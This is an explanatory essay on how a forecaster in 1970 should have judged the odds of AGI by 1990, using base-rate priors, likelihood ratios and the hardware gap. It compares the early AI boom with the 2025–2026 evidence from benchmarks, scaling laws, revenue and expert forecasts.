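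The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities, though the field kept growing elsewhere. The Lighthill report added little evidence about AGI beyond what a careful reader could have known in 1970. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the combinatorial explosion in 1957, and a forecaster who had already allowed for it had no reason to lengthen a timeline again because Lighthill, an eminent mathematician, also pointed it out.

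### Telling good critics from bad

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus are easy to pick out in hindsight as the critics worth reading, but in the 1960s they competed for attention with writers such as Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI in 1961. Taube also thought that computers could not translate well, so a reader who judged critics only by their conclusions could not have distinguished him from Bar-Hillel.

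Taube's arguments were much worse, and Muehlhauser gave up reading after four chapters. Taube relied heavily on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He took this to rule out machine intelligence, but he never seems to explain why the theorem would limit a machine and not a human brain. He also argued that translation needs intuition and that computers have none, with little support beyond another appeal to Gödel. He apparently denied that machines could learn, though he admitted that programs had learned to play checkers.

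An outsider with no technical training could have tested each argument by asking whether it also applied to people. Taube's use of Gödel fails, because it would seem to rule out human intelligence as well. Bar-Hillel's example passes, because any child who knows what a playpen is can understand the sentence about the box. Dreyfus's arguments have mixed results. His chess player does notice the undefended rook. But he also argued that a computer betting on horses could never consider every relevant fact, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or a jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Papert replied that people overlook such facts too, and that Dreyfus was asking the machine for superhuman intelligence.

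Checking whether a critic could explain the successes would also have helped. Bar-Hillel explained why the first years of translation research had gone so well, and Dreyfus gave reasons why logic and checkers suited computers better than conversation. Both also recommended a practical use for computers. Dreyfus wrote that a chess player who could call on a machine to work out the details would be a "formidable opponent". Taube's arguments did not allow for partial success, so the checkers program was already an embarrassment to him.

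Credentials were a less reliable guide. Bar-Hillel had been the first professional in machine translation, but he never wrote a translation program. Many computer scientists found Dreyfus's background in European philosophy irrelevant, and his comparison of AI with alchemy made him easy to dismiss as hostile. Papert also caught him in errors. A reader who looked up the twenty-move claim or heard about the chess game might reasonably have stopped there, and would have missed the best available account of why symbolic programs were stalling.

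Muehlhauser tried to guess how he would have judged AI's prospects at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have been swept up in the excitement. With more than 40 hours and a serious forecast to make, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. These figures are guesses made with hindsight. Still, 40 hours is one working week, a small effort compared with the millions of dollars a year ARPA was by then spending on AI.

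## How far the evidence should have moved a forecaster in 1970

This section estimates the probability that a forecaster in 1970 should have given to AGI arriving in the 20 years from 1971 to 1990, a period close to the dates that the field's best-known optimists had named. The forecaster could have learned a great deal about AI's successes and troubles from a week of reading, but would still have needed a way to turn that evidence into a probability. One way is to start from the base rate for ambitious research and then ask how much the programs, the money and the experts' predictions should change it.

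### A starting estimate

By the end of 1970, researchers had been trying for 14 years without building AGI. A forecaster can't estimate the yearly chance of success by dividing successes by years, because that gives zero and would rule out every invention nobody has made yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the classic fix, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That makes one success in 16 attempts, so the chance for 1971 is 1 in 16.

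Laplace's rule gives hard problems far too high a chance of early success. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson keeps the rule's single virtual (imaginary) success but adds many more virtual failures, because ambitious research rarely succeeds straight away. If there are g virtual attempts in all, the chance of success in the first year, called the first-trial probability, is 1/g. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(g + n).

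A 20-year forecast needs the chance that all 20 years fail. With g = 300 and n = 14, the chance of failure is 313/314 in 1971, 314/315 in 1972, and so on up to 332/333 in 1990. When the forecaster multiplies these fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and only 313/333 is left. The chance of success is the remaining 20/333, or 6%. For any number of future years m, the same cancelling gives:

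chance of success = m / (g − 1 + n + m)

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | First 20 years, judged in 1956 | 1971–1990, judged in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Laplace's rule | 95% | 57% |
| 1 in 50 | An optimistic reading of past technologies | 29% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | Top of Davidson's preferred range | 17% | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | Davidson's central estimate | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 2.0% | 1.9% |

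The 14 years without AGI make little difference, except under Laplace's rule. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries should barely change their forecast after 14 years without it. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which is also the hardest number to choose.

Davidson chooses his estimate by comparing AGI with other things that people have found hard to do. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years. He then lowers the estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures and AGI may be unusually ambitious. A well-known mathematical conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being settled in any given year, and applying that rate to AGI would make the forecast for 1990 about 10%. But proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, and Davidson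 considers this the least informative of his comparisons.

### Counting researchers instead of years

A year should offer more chances of success when hundreds of people work on a problem than when ten do. In the version of the model that counts each 1% increase in accumulated researcher-years as a try, Davidson sets the chance of success per try so that a field growing at an ordinary rate gets the same forecast as before. He takes the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014.

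AI was growing faster than that. If the number of researchers rose as fast as SIGART's membership, at 19% a year, the field made about four times as many attempts each year as an ordinary one. The 14 failed years then count as about 58 ordinary years, and the next 20 count as about 83. With g still at 300, the formula gives 83/440, which raises the probability from 6% to 19%.

This result depends on several assumptions. The 19% comes from SIGART's membership between 1969 and 1973, which is only a rough guide to the number of researchers, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have seen most of that data. The calculation also assumes that the growth continues until 1990, when the field would be 32 times as large. If the number of researchers grew by 10% a year instead, the forecast would be 12%. If 19% were right but the ordinary rate were 8.6%, a higher figure that Davidson also tries, the forecast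 would be about 11%. A forecaster who wanted to allow for growth without relying on the most dramatic figure could reasonably have used 12%.

Both ways of counting assume that AGI could be achieved in a single lucky year. Davidson also considers a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%. Early success is then less likely, because every achievement has to be completed. The 6% falls to about 5% if there are two achievements, 4% if there are five and 2% if there are ten. This version suits 1970 rather well, because vision, language, planning and learning were subjects of separate programs and nobody knew how to combine them.

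### Hindsight in the model

The model dates from 2021. A forecaster in 1970 could have done the arithmetic, since Laplace's rule was almost 200 years old, but might have chosen different inputs. Davidson regards the failure to build AGI by 2020 as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1 in 20 and a weak reason to reject those above 1 in 100, but the 1970 forecaster could not have known about that failure.

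Recent history also looked more encouraging in 1970. The Manhattan Project had produced an atomic bomb in about three years, and Americans had landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Anyone who took these as typical would have picked a first-trial probability of 1 in 50 or higher, which gives a forecast of at least 24%.

A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* gives a good reason to leave out the Moon landing, which mostly required scaling up known methods enormously. AI researchers still had to discover their methods. Controlled nuclear fusion was an equally available and less encouraging comparison, because physicists had pursued it since about 1950 without producing useful power. The central 6% may therefore be a little low for someone living in 1970, but nothing in the research record supported 57%.

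### What the programs, money and predictions added

None of these figures accounts for what AI programs could do. A forecaster can add that evidence by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 1990 than if it won't. A 6% chance is odds of 6 to 94, so a ratio of 2 makes the odds 12 to 94, or 11%. A ratio of 5 gives 24%, and a ratio of 10 gives 39%.

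A likelihood ratio is high only if the evidence would be rare in a world where AGI is far away. Even if the programs of the 1960s were certain to appear in a world where AGI arrives by 1990, a ratio of 10 implies that they had at most a 10% chance of appearing otherwise. A ratio of 5 implies at most a 20% chance.

Those limits are too low for theorem provers, calculus programs and chess programs. Some very able people had just acquired the first machines that could manipulate symbols. They chose their own problems and had more reason to publish successes than failures. Some impressive programs were likely whether AGI was 20 years away or 200. If the chance of such programs was 95% in the first case and 50% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.9.

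Even doubling the odds is generous. The formula also gives 11% if the first-trial probability is 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 300, so doubling the odds amounts to deciding that AGI is about half as hard as it seemed before anyone had written a program. That is a large conclusion to draw from programs that solved small puzzles and played chess at the level of an average tournament player.

Money and expert predictions added little evidence beyond the demonstrations. If the three had been independent and each had deserved a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would have been 8 and the forecast would have risen to 34%. But ARPA's officials had seen the same programs as everyone else, often with the programmers as guides, and the researchers who made the boldest predictions had written some of those programs themselves. ARPA was also willing to back long shots, and people who devote their careers to a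 problem tend to think they can solve it. Given the demonstrations, the grants and predictions were therefore nearly as likely if AGI was far off as if it was near.

Ratios of about 1.1 for funding and 1.2 for the predictions seem fair. Together with 1.9 for the programs, they multiply to 2.5, which gives a forecast of 14%. A forecaster who has already counted the growth in researchers should leave out funding, because it paid for much of that growth. A round figure of 2 for the combined ratio is therefore reasonable.

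A ratio of 5 or 10 would have required a different kind of result, such as the General Problem Solver reading a description of a new puzzle and drawing up its own table of actions, or a calculus program going on to learn algebra from a textbook. Either result would have been surprising if AGI were a century away, but no laboratory had a program that could do such things.

### Whether the experts deserved more trust

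A ratio of 1.2 may seem too low for predictions by a field's founders. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the best argument for trusting them more. It concludes that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time. Some of the signatories had built computers or programming languages, so they knew from experience what machines could and couldn't do. The signatories also broke the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. The paper argues that, by every reasonable measure, their forecast should have been more reliable than those of an outsider such as Dreyfus, but it turned out to be less reliable.

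One reply is that the founders had the wrong kind of experience. They had learned quickly whether a program worked, but nobody had ever learned whether a 20-year forecast about AI was accurate. Armstrong and colleagues cite research which found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when the task repeats, feedback comes quickly, and they can divide the problem into parts. They do badly on unique problems with little feedback, especially when they disagree with one another, and predicting the date of AGI is such a problem.

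By 1961, computer scientists were already disagreeing in public about how close computers were to thinking. In a talk that year, quoted by Muehlhauser, Claude Shannon described a chart by the mathematician Edward Moore that ranked computer scientists from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Shannon's own position was "a little left of center", towards the believers. Because qualified people disagreed so widely, the confidence of one group was weak evidence.

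Later data support the same view. Armstrong and colleagues examined predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise did not noticeably narrow the range. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known this. Muehlhauser points out that the best-known studies of poor expert forecasting came decades later, and that governments of the 1950s and 1960s took long-range forecasting very seriously. He thinks he would have had less reason then than now to dismiss a technical expert's prediction.

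Another reply draws on a distinction Armstrong and colleagues make between "grind", hard work that will reliably reach a goal, and insight, which requires an idea nobody has had yet. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to schedule. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still open when the paper appeared. No expert in 1970 could have had good grounds for naming the year someone would settle it. The Dartmouth proposers treated AI as largely grind once they had divided it into parts, although they admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the programs.

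A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* objects that the proposal was more like an estimate for an industrial project, with a stated scope, staff and schedule, than a forecast. People who write such estimates often start with the deadline and budget and then fit the work to them. This is a plausible account of a plan for ten people and two months, and it suggests that outsiders could learn more from the summer timetable about what a foundation might pay for than about how hard the problem was.

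By 1970, the founders also had some feedback on their predictions. The summer at Dartmouth had not solved the problems of language or abstraction, and Simon's ten-year predictions had failed. Even someone who had been right to trust these experts in 1956 now had good reason to trust their predicted dates less.

### The hardware gap

A sceptic in 1970 could also have asked whether any existing computer was big enough to be intelligent. In 1963 Shannon put the number of neurons in the human brain at about ten billion (the modern estimate is 86 billion), while the nerve nets simulated so far had a few thousand at most. He added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them. As Muehlhauser also records, Shannon had explained in 1961 that a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate any machine, including a brain if a brain is one. But the programmer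 needs an exact description of the machine, and the imitation usually runs much more slowly than the original.

The PDP-10, a computer used in several leading AI laboratories around 1970, ran a few hundred thousand instructions a second and could address about 9 million bits of main memory. If each of ten billion neurons sends ten pulses a second, the brain handles 100 billion pulses a second, several hundred thousand times the PDP-10's rate. Equating a pulse with an instruction is crude, but a tenfold error in either direction would still leave a huge gap.

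The gap in memory was smaller by some estimates. In 1950 Alan Turing reported guesses of between ten billion and a million billion bits for the brain, and he favoured the lower end. He thought a machine with about a billion bits might pass for human in a five-minute typed conversation by around 2000. The PDP-10 had about a hundredth of that memory.

But computers were improving very quickly. Shannon expected components to shrink within a decade about as much as they had when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years. If computing speed also doubled every year, it would close a several-hundred-thousand-fold gap in 18 or 19 years, or by about 1989. If it doubled every two years, the date would be about 2007.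 Moore had not predicted computing speed, and his forecast went no further than 1975, so the forecaster could not have relied on the earlier date.

In a 1976 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers had about a millionth of the processing power of an intelligent nervous system, and he blamed this for the field's disappointing progress. A forecaster in 1970 could not have read the essay, but could have made a similar estimate from Shannon's count of neurons and a computer manual. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) says that prophecies of human-level AI on a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power discredited some of the research when they failed.

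Many researchers at the time thought programming was the main obstacle. At the 1961 discussion with Shannon, Minsky said it was still possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

Minsky's view was less foolish than that number makes it seem. Computers already beat people easily at arithmetic with far fewer parts than a brain, so a count of neurons might greatly exaggerate the computing power that intelligence needs. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* compares the brain to a muscle, which contains vast numbers of fibres but which an engineer can replace with a few hydraulic cylinders. Another commenter guesses that a handwritten chess program would easily have beaten a small network of simulated neurons.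 That result would have reassured the optimists.

The hardware gap was therefore a reason to lower the forecast, but not a decisive one. If AGI needs as much computing power as a brain, and that power arrives in 1989 at the earliest, AGI could realistically arrive only in the last two years before the deadline. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of that is below 1%. A forecaster who thought there was a one-in-three chance that AGI needs that much computing power would have lowered the original 6% to about 4%.

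### A forecast for the end of 1970

Combining these adjustments requires judgement at every step, but it shows which ones matter. The forecasts from calendar years (6%) and from moderate growth in researchers (12%) average 9%. A likelihood ratio of 2 for the programs and predictions raises this to 17%.

Anyone who had looked closely at those programs could also have ruled out AGI in the next few years. For cases like this, Davidson suggests calculating as if several more years had already passed without AGI. Ruling out AGI before 1976 changes the original calculation from 20/333 to 15/333, which lowers the forecast by about a quarter. The same reduction lowers 17% to about 13%, and a one-in-three chance that AGI needs brain-scale hardware lowers that to about 9%.

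Someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 could have ended near 2%, and someone who believed in 19% growth could have ended above 20%. Either estimate would have been defensible in 1970, but 90% would not. Muehlhauser wonders whether early researchers' optimism would have persuaded him to give even their grandest predictions a chance of, say, 10%, which would have been about right on these figures.

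Without the ratio of 2 for the signals, the same steps end at about 5%, so the famous programs and confident predictions added only about four percentage points. The rest comes from the base rate and the growing number of people working on the problem. A 9% chance of machines that could do nearly all mental work within 20 years was still a good reason to take AGI seriously, because it would matter to any government.

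### Missed dates and justified forecasts

AGI did not arrive by 1990, but how much this counts against a forecast depends on how confident the forecaster was. Davidson illustrates the principle with a button whose behavior depends on a hidden coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. When someone presses the button once and hears nothing, the chance that the coin landed heads drops from 50% to 17%, because silence was unlikely after heads and almost certain after tails.

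Suppose that three people in 1970 gave AGI a 90%, 20% and 5% chance of arriving by 1990. They therefore gave chances of 10%, 80% and 95% to the actual outcome, which was that it did not arrive. Anyone who had trusted the first two equally should afterwards have favoured the second by eight to one. But the outcome favours the third person over the second by only about 1.2 to one, so it barely helps to decide whether 5% or 20% was the better forecast. About ten independent forecasts of 20% would all have to miss to be as surprising as a single miss at 90%.

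The formula shows the same contrast. The 20 further years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 314 to 1 in 334 for someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. For someone who used Laplace's rule, the chance falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 36.

Whether the evidence of its time justified a forecast is a separate question from whether the forecast came true. A reader who accepted Mortimer Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem would have been correct that no AGI would appear by 1990, but for a bad reason. The Dartmouth proposal was badly wrong, though its reasoning was mostly sensible. A critic needs many forecasts to test whether someone's probabilities are justified. About one in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

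Nobody can run that test on a single event such as AGI, but researchers had also made predictions with shorter deadlines. By 1970, six of these, from Simon, Dostert and Gelernter, had passed their deadlines and failed. Those failures could not show whether AGI would take 20 years or 200, but they were a good reason to distrust any early date the same people gave with confidence.

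## The same signals in the deep learning era

In 1970, demonstrations, grants and confident researchers were easy to find, but trend data was scarce and there were almost no paying customers. A forecaster at the end of 2026 has figures for all six signals.

Todd gives the recent results in mathematics and the revenue. Epoch AI tracked several other tests through 2025 while scoring the predictions of 421 people who had answered a survey on AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote for the evaluation group METR, gives data on how well OpenAI's models predict text. Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* gives the spending, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the latest poll of experts.

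| Signal | The early period | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gains across many tasks | The General Problem Solver went from two tasks in 1963 to eleven in 1969, most of them small puzzles | During 2025 the best scores rose from 24.5% to 72.6% on simple computer-use tasks and from 35% to 82% on professional cybersecurity contests |
| Success outside demonstrations | SAINT solved 84 of 86 calculus problems in 1961, 54 of them from MIT examinations | OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October |
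| A measured trend | The best chess program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to between 1239 and 1523 in 1967 | The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year |
| Growth in money | ARPA's computing office had $23 million in 1970 ($200 million in 2026 dollars), only part of it for AI | Companies were on course to spend $650–700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 |
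| Expert forecasts | The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years | The median expert in the 2026 panel said 2050, or 24 years |
| Use and revenue | AI had almost no customers in 1967, when time-shared computing earned about $20 million a year | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026 |

### Problems without known answers

The early theorem provers worked on results already in books. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by AI agents and checked by computer. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward.

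An open problem is a much better test than SHRDLU's dialogue or the Russian sentences of 1954, because nobody can fit a program by hand to an unknown answer. Companies can still choose which successes to announce, so a count of solved problems does not show how often the models fail. But mathematicians chose the Millennium problems for their importance in 2000, long before any AI company could influence the choice.

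Researchers had also predicted that such a result was unlikely to come soon. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd was more optimistic than most but gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He also underestimated progress on problems with known answers. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

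The survey gives a rough idea of how surprising this early solution was, whereas someone looking at a calculus program in 1970 had to guess. But unexpectedly early success in mathematics may not mean that AGI is closer than expected. Computers can check many mathematical answers, so a model can be trained on them with immediate feedback. Someone who expected AI to master checkable work decades before everything else would not conclude from these proofs that the rest was close. Hao Wang's programs are a precedent for this caution, because their rapid gains did not spread beyond logic.

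### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that relates a model's error in predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it. The usual measure of error is pretraining loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Because loss has fallen along a smooth curve as training runs have grown, a laboratory can train some small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

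In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

AI had no such tool in 1970. The nearest equivalent was calculating the combinatorial explosion, and the results were discouraging. Chess ratings showed a trend, but there were too few of them to narrow down a date.

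OpenAI has published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when it guesses the next word. Cotra and Denain found that the decline in log-perplexity became about seven times as steep in February 2026. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase, so the change may differ for other kinds of text. The graph plots loss against time rather than computing power, so it doesn't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

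The connection between loss and useful ability is looser. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In 2026, progress on measures of what OpenAI's models can do did not speed up as much as progress on loss, and researchers disagree about why. Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* (2023) that nobody understood deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

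Other researchers therefore measure ability directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and several curves to four measures of capability, then checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster with two chess ratings could not have tested a fit this way, because there was no data to leave out.

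Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale for AI has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer, but ten more points on a test may be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. Without equal units, apparent acceleration could be an artefact of the test. This is a strong objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but a much weaker one to claims that it is improving, since on any scale a model that solves open problems is more capable than one that fails school algebra.

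Tests hard enough for current AI models are also running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that models are reaching the ceiling even of METR's tests, which rank tasks by how long they take a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. In 1970, by contrast, measurement was difficult because most programs could not attempt the same tasks as one another.

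### Computing power, methods and data

A trend is safer to extend if people know what drives it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. A forecast based only on how much computing power companies can afford, such as a simple version of Karnofsky's biological anchors, would miss the improvement that comes from better algorithms.

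In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the progress in pretraining came from better text rather than better model designs. They collected a public training recipe and body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

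Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan mentions, so the proportions may differ for leading models. Large models can probably tolerate messier text. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure. They point out that the internet contains limited text. If text written by AI models turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. They have no particular reason to expect this, but it is a concrete way a smooth curve could end.

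### Paying customers

AI companies' sales grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. Half of the people in the survey scored by Epoch AI thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. Yet their median forecast for the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast pace, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

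The early enthusiasts made errors in the other direction, and they had no sales figures to check their views against. Investment today still depends partly on expectations. The $650–700 billion for infrastructure is six or seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although data centres last for years and serve other customers too. Investors may be wrong about future demand, as ARPA's officials could have been about AI, but the $100 billion in revenue came from customers already using the products.

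Sales have not yet led to a large change in the economy. Todd finds no big effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters had predicted, and AI helped with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. In a study reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is evidently only one of the steps between an idea and a product that people want. AGI would by definition be able to do the other steps too.

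### The case for discounting the signals

The founders of AI had working programs, steady funding and more knowledge of the subject than anyone else when AGI was still more than 50 years away, and their boldest predictions were off by decades. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that impressive programs, big budgets and confident experts appear whenever a new technique works, whether or not it leads to AGI. The sceptic would say that people who now treat these signals as strong evidence that AGI is near are repeating the mistake on a larger scale.

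The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, presents this case as a list that begins with Simon and Newell. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent recent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and one was correct: AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

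Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has a more careful reason for discounting benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, he expects AGI to take decades because he doubts that benchmarks track progress towards it, not because he expects scores to rise slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, probably the best-known sceptics, hold a position that does not depend on what happened in the 1960s. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they caution that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, is a poor reason to adopt their view.

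The Archive does depend on it, but gives each early forecast only a sentence or so of comment. It attributes the three-to-eight-year forecast in *Life* to Minsky without mentioning that he denied it, and quotes Simon on "any work" without his remarks about comparative advantage. It sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open" and has no category for those that came true, so it can't show how often AI predictions fail.

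It also matters how late the predictions were. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Many of those predictions would count as failures in a ledger, but they missed by far less than Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion, which came true 30 years after his deadline.

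The early cases support giving measurements much more weight than demonstrations, funding or expert confidence. The Georgetown translations, SHRDLU's dialogue, ARPA's grants and the founders' confidence all made AI look closer than it was. Measurements gave a more accurate picture. Chess ratings implied that a computer would become champion later than Simon predicted, and the ALPAC committee's comparisons with human translators counted against machine translation.

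Discounting such signals can also be a mistake, as Aaronson learned. In 2009 he said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. He thought he was modestly admitting ignorance, but he later saw that he had demanded evidence from people who expected dramatic change but not from those who expected none.

### The case that today's evidence is different

Todd and Matthews both emphasise how often recent progress beat expectations. Their case is strongest alongside the comparison in the table. SAINT could integrate and Mac Hack could play chess, but neither could do any part of the other's task. A single model can now prove theorems, write software and operate a computer. Epoch AI found that models' scores on its five benchmarks tended to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. Outsiders set many of the tests, and millions of customers use the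 models for tasks that no developer chose.

Matthews dismissed worries about advanced AI in a 2015 article for Vox. He had assumed that if the danger was real, universities, insurers and banks would already be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions were poor forecasters and gives more weight to the people who took AI seriously early. Two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, came 3rd and 14th of the 421 people in Epoch's survey.

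Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use current measurements to forecast when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their favourite method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers now. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. One doubling takes it to 1, so they work twice as fast, and another takes it to 2, so they work three times as fast. They extend these doublings until the speed-up is large enough.

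This method relies on a measured trend in valuable work, which no forecaster had in 1970. It also has a weakness, because while chess forecasters knew the world champion's rating, Lifland and colleagues have to estimate how large a speed-up would make the engineers unnecessary. They turned to this method partly because they had the same problem with METR's tests, where nobody knows what length of task a model must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer.

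Wang's and Slagle's programs are the hardest early cases to reconcile with this view. They achieved real, measured successes on problems that Wang and Slagle had not written, yet those successes provided almost no evidence about AGI. Measurement is therefore not enough on its own. Today's evidence differs because it combines measurement with breadth, which is greatest in work that a computer can check.

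Accurately predicting next year's models does not show that someone is right about AGI. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. Todd's scoring covers forecasts made in the past two years, and Matthews does not discuss the 1956–1974 period. Aaronson mentions it only to recall critics who told him that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, was no different from ELIZA. The comparison was poor, since ELIZA only matched handwritten patterns.

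### The case for a modest correction

Muehlhauser accepts that early AI was over-hyped, but thinks people often exaggerate how much. His study suggests that the history contains only one large failed attempt to predict AGI. The expert systems boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful products for narrow tasks, so its collapse was not a second one. The long list of individual predictions also contains less information than it seems to, because about 70% come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

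A simple calculation shows how little one failure should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks signals like these are equally likely to be good or poor predictors of AGI. If they are good, AGI follows within 20 years half the time, and if they are poor, it follows 5% of the time. The forecaster should then put the chance of AGI within 20 years at about 28%. After one surge that did not lead to AGI, the signals are about twice as likely to be poor as good, and the chance for the next surge falls to 21%. After four such failures, it would be 8%.

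The number of failures therefore matters, and it depends on which cases one counts. Machine translation also had a celebrated demonstration, rapidly growing budgets and a collapse, but its goal was much narrower than AGI, so counting it as half a case seems fairer than ignoring it. However, the calculation treats the two surges as equally good evidence, and the table gives several reasons to think the signals are better now.

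The 1972 poll supports this view because it shows that Simon and Minsky did not speak for their whole field. If most researchers were never very optimistic, the early surge is weaker evidence that experts as a group become too optimistic. But that also makes today's opinions more notable, since the median answer has fallen from 50 years in 1972 to 24 years now.

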